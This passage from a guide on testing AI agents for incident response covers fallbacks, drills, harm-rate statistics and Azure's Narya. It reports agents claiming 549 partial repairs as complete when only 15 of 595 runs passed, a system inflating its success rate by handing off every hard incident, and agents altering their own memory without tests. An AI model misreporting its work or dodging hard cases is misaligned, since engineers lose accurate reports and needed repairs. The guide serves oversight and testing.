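A component that is working correctly can still send a dangerous request if the request arrives late. Jarmak describes a program that still tries to make a change because it has not been notified that it lost its authority. The remedy is to give each new owner of the incident a higher number and have the platform reject any request with a lower one. To test this, a team can hold back a rollback request, hand the incident to an engineer, and then release the request to check that the platform rejects it and nothing changes.

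Crashing the actuating code tests a different weakness. If the code stops after moving a copy but before recording the move, it should read the copy's actual state when it restarts. If it relies on its own record instead, it will repeat the move. Jarmak recommends stopping a program at several points, including this one, because a system that recovers from a crash at one point may fail at another.

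#### The whole chain

Once the handovers work, the team can inject faults and let the system run from alert to recovery. Some of these tests should combine two faults. Twelve of Fu and colleagues' tasks have more than one fault, and in 595 runs the agent made only part of the necessary repair. It declared 549 of those repairs complete, but only 15 of the 595 runs passed. For the payment service, the team could combine the unbounded cache with a wrong network port in checkout. The system passes if it repairs both faults, or if it repairs one and reports that the service is still unhealthy.

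Faults in the monitoring need their own tests, with and without a fault in the service:

- **Missing data.** The team stops the log collector. The system should record a gap and not conclude that there are no errors.
- **Frozen data.** A memory reading stays at 50% while real memory use rises. This is harder to notice, because the reading looks healthy.
- **Delayed data.** Metrics arrive ten minutes late, so a repair appears to have failed when it has worked.
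- **Renamed data.** A new release changes the name of a log field that a detection rule depends on.

If only the monitoring is broken, the right response is to call an engineer and leave the service alone.

#### Every step of the fallback ladder

A team can force each fallback by making the step before it fail.

| Fallback | How to force it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | Have the rollback break payments on one copy | The old release is back within 2 minutes |
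| Simpler controller | Delete the saved release so that the undo fails | Fixed code limits retries and the agent loses write access |
| Advice only | Keep memory filling despite restarts for 10 minutes | The agent can still read and recommend, but a test write fails |
| On-call engineer | Leave the system in the advice-only mode | The engineer's phone rings and the handover record is complete |
| Wider response team | Have the engineer ignore the call | The team's phones ring after 10 minutes |
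| Holding state | Have the team ignore it too | Checkout begins storing payments 15 minutes later |

The team should test more than one kind of failed undo. The guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove for STRATUS doesn't cover an undo that fails. An undo that reverses only some of the changes is probably worse than one that plainly fails, because part of the service looks normal. The team should also have an engineer accept the call and then disconnect, to check that the lock expires.

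#### Live drills

Chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing failures in a running system to learn whether it copes, can also test what a sandbox lacks, such as real phones, tired engineers and forgotten dependencies. Zhao and colleagues allow such experiments if somebody has approved them in advance and limited their scope.

A first live drill might cut off the logs from one of the six payment copies on a weekday afternoon. The team writes down that it expects the agent to mark the logs as missing and leave the copy alone. It also sets a limit on failed payments, and a person outside the system ends the drill if that limit is reached. To test the holding state, the team could divert 1% of traffic, which adds only 4,320 payments an hour to the queue, and then check that every stored payment went through exactly once.

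A drill in which a call goes unanswered is easy to run because it doesn't require breaking anything in the service. Engineers who know the date of a drill will keep their phones nearby, so only unannounced drills measure how long people really take to answer.

### What to count

Success rate alone can favor a system that avoids work. For example, if 60 of 100 incidents are easy and 40 are hard, a system that hands every hard incident to an engineer can have a higher success rate than one that tries to repair all 100.

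| | Tries everything | Hands over hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Easy incidents repaired | 57 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Hard incidents repaired | 20 of 40 | None attempted |
| Success among attempted incidents | 77% | 90% |
| Success among all incidents | 77% | 54% |

The timid system's advertised figure is 90%, although it is worse at the easy incidents and no help with the hard ones. It could still be the better choice if a failed repair of a hard incident does serious damage. To decide, a team needs to know how often each system did harm and whether its escalations were justified.

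| Measure | What to count | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Lasting repairs, as a share of all eligible incidents | Leaving out the incidents handed over |
| Harmful actions | Lost data, new failures, and changes outside the action envelope | Ignoring damage that a later undo repaired |
| Needless escalations | Handovers that no rule required, where the system's own repair would have worked | Assuming that every handover is safe |
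| Missed escalations | Actions taken when a rule required a handover | Forgiving those that happened to work |
| Time to recovery | Minutes from the first failed payment to full recovery | Leaving out incidents that the system never repaired |

In a sandbox, a team can count needless escalations by trying each withheld repair on a second copy of the service. If a system withholds 40 repairs and 15 of them work on the copy, its escalation triggers are probably too sensitive.

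The choice of average can hide failures too. Tian and colleagues report the median repair time for successful repairs only. An agent that repaired two of ten faults in three minutes each and never repaired the rest would have a median of three minutes. Counting each unrepaired fault as 30 minutes, as Clark and colleagues do, would give a mean of 24.6 minutes.

Harmful actions also need to be counted separately. SRE-Marathon halves an agent's score if the agent attempts any forbidden operation during a run, but further attempts don't lower the score again.

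### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system completes 300 trials without a harmful action. If its true rate of harm were 1%, the probability of such a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049,

or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper bound *p* after *n* clean trials satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*.

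Bounding the rate at 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. An agent that handles 180 of a team's 200 payment incidents a year, as in the earlier example, would need almost 17 years to accumulate that many. A sandbox can run 3,000 trials in days, but the bound then applies only to the faults simulated in the sandbox.

The test also often fails good systems. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would cause harm at least once in 300 trials 78% of the time. After one harmful action in 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the team needs about 474 trials in total, without further harm, to bring it back to 1%. The team shouldn't restart the count after each failure, because a system with a 1% rate has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

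#### Correlated incidents

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If one faulty release causes ten similar incidents in an afternoon, the agent will probably handle all ten well or all ten badly. For *n* trials in groups of *m*, with a correlation of ρ within each group, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With 300 trials in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of trials is about 55 and the bound is about 5%. If every group behaves as one incident, the effective number is 30 and the bound is 9.5%.

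Benchmarks have the same limitation. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials, but on only 20 tasks. Even if one agent had run every trial without causing harm, 20 independent tasks would support an upper bound of only about 14% on its rate of harm. Repeating a task shows how consistent an agent is, but reveals little about other faults.

#### Changes during the count

A model update can invalidate earlier trials. If a supplier replaces the model after 200 clean trials and the next 100 are also clean, only those 100 count for the new model, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%. The old trials still count for components that didn't change, such as the gate, but not for the chain as a whole.

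The mix of incidents can also change. A bound from a year of restarts and rollbacks doesn't cover a database failover, however many trials succeeded. A team also can't claim a new bound by fixing a failure and rerunning the same 300 cases, because it has now adjusted the system to those cases.

### Narya's production comparison

The strongest evidence about outcomes in Zhao and colleagues' survey is for Narya. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes the system after 15 months in Microsoft's Azure cloud. When Narya predicts that a physical host will fail within seven days, it can move the host's virtual machines (VMs) elsewhere, keep new VMs off the host, reload the host's operating system, or do nothing.

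Narya separates prediction, decision and learning, and chooses from a fixed list of actions with safety rules and rate limits. To compare actions, it assigns them at random to machines with the same predicted fault and counts the VM interruptions that follow. The main measure is the number of interruptions a year for every 100 VMs:

rate = interruptions / total VM-days × 365 × 100.

For example, 50 interruptions among 10,000 VMs in 30 days give a rate of about 6.

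Several details make the comparison fair. A machine always receives the same action within an experiment, because its repeated failures aren't independent. Counting starts when Narya decides, so the count for a slow action includes interruptions that occur before it takes effect. Narya also counts interruptions on the machines that receive the moved VMs, so the result includes harm from the actions.

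In March 2020, nine experiments together produced 26.2% fewer interruptions from the targeted hardware failures than the earlier fixed policy would have. Always choosing the best of the tested actions would have reduced them by 35.4%. Over the months the paper reports, the reduction mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Narya had been in service for 15 months, but the headline figure covers only March 2020.

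About 79% of its warnings were correct, and it predicted 51% of the relevant failures. It could still reduce interruptions because many of its actions do little harm when a warning is wrong. For example, keeping new VMs off a healthy machine for a week wastes some capacity but doesn't interrupt customers.

Results in production also contradicted earlier tests. After a few promising offline trials, Levy and colleagues tried reloading the operating system on 51 machines with disk-controller errors, but it failed on all of them because they didn't meet the conditions for it. For the same fault, an experiment with moving VMs early took almost five months to show a clear benefit, mainly because many machines failed too quickly or were already too damaged for the move to work. Moving them early had seemed an obvious improvement because 85% of affected machines had gone on to fail within a week.

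Outdated rules sometimes caused Narya to flag many healthy machines in a short time, and a change in telemetry format removed signals it depended on. Narya also caused some customer harm that its measure didn't include, so the team began watching support tickets. Rate limits and separate monitoring of Narya helped contain these problems.

The comparison is good evidence for narrow actions and continuous measurement. It doesn't show that a split system is safer than a single agent, because both sides of each experiment used the same architecture and differed only in the action. Most of the authors worked for Microsoft, and the absolute interruption rates are confidential. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* reports that a larger system that builds on Narya, in operation since 2024, has further cut reboots by more than 36%. It is unclear how much of that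 reduction comes from Narya's method.

### Promotion, demotion and retesting

Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically. Rolling back one copy of the payment service to an earlier release qualifies if the compatibility check works, but a database failover doesn't. They would give a system more authority based on what it has done safely at its current level.

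For the rollback, a team might set criteria like these:

| Promotion | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| From read-only investigation to approved rollbacks | Replay of 100 past incidents, eight weeks in shadow mode, and a pass on every handover test |
| From approved to automatic rollbacks of one copy | 300 independent sandbox trials and 30 approved live rollbacks without harm, plus a drill of every fallback |
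| From one copy to several | New trials at the larger size |

The 30 live rollbacks only put an upper bound of 9.5% on the rate of harm, which is too high to justify automating actions that could do serious damage. They are useful mainly for finding differences between the sandbox and production. Jarmak recommends widening authority one class of action at a time, without counting evidence from one class toward another, and always requiring approval for some actions.

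Demotion should need much less evidence. One harmful rollback is enough, because waiting for a statistically clear result would mean accepting more harm. Zhao and colleagues also suggest watching for changes in how often the system declines cases, how often engineers override it, how often it undoes its own work, and what each investigation costs. A sudden fall in declined cases could mean that the system has improved or that a trigger has stopped working.

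After a planned change, the team can retest the affected component and everything that depends on its output.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Past incidents, the handover to the rule table, then shadow mode |
| New telemetry format | Detection, diagnosis and the missing-data tests |
| New gate rule | Forbidden requests, and permitted ones that the rule might block by mistake |
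| New database format | Rollback compatibility, undo and the simpler controller |
| New on-call schedule or phone system | The unanswered-call drill |

One practical advantage of splitting is that testing a new phone system doesn't require another 300 rollbacks. A new diagnosing model requires more retesting, because every later component acts on its output.

When comparing models, the team should look at individual incidents as well as the totals. If a new model solves 12 incidents that the old one missed but fails 8 that the old one solved, the total improves by 4, but the 8 new failures may include the one fault for which the rule table permits an automatic rollback.

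Du and colleagues apply similar caution to what an agent learns. At Argonne's X-ray source, a proposed change to an agent's memory or skills should take effect only after evaluation, expert review and approval, with a version number and a way to undo it. Otherwise an agent could change its behaviour without triggering the tests.

Engineers can also turn each real incident into a test once they have confirmed its cause. The outdated compatibility list would be a good first one. The team should hold back some incidents and test on them only before a promotion, because a system tuned on every known incident will perform better on those than on new ones.
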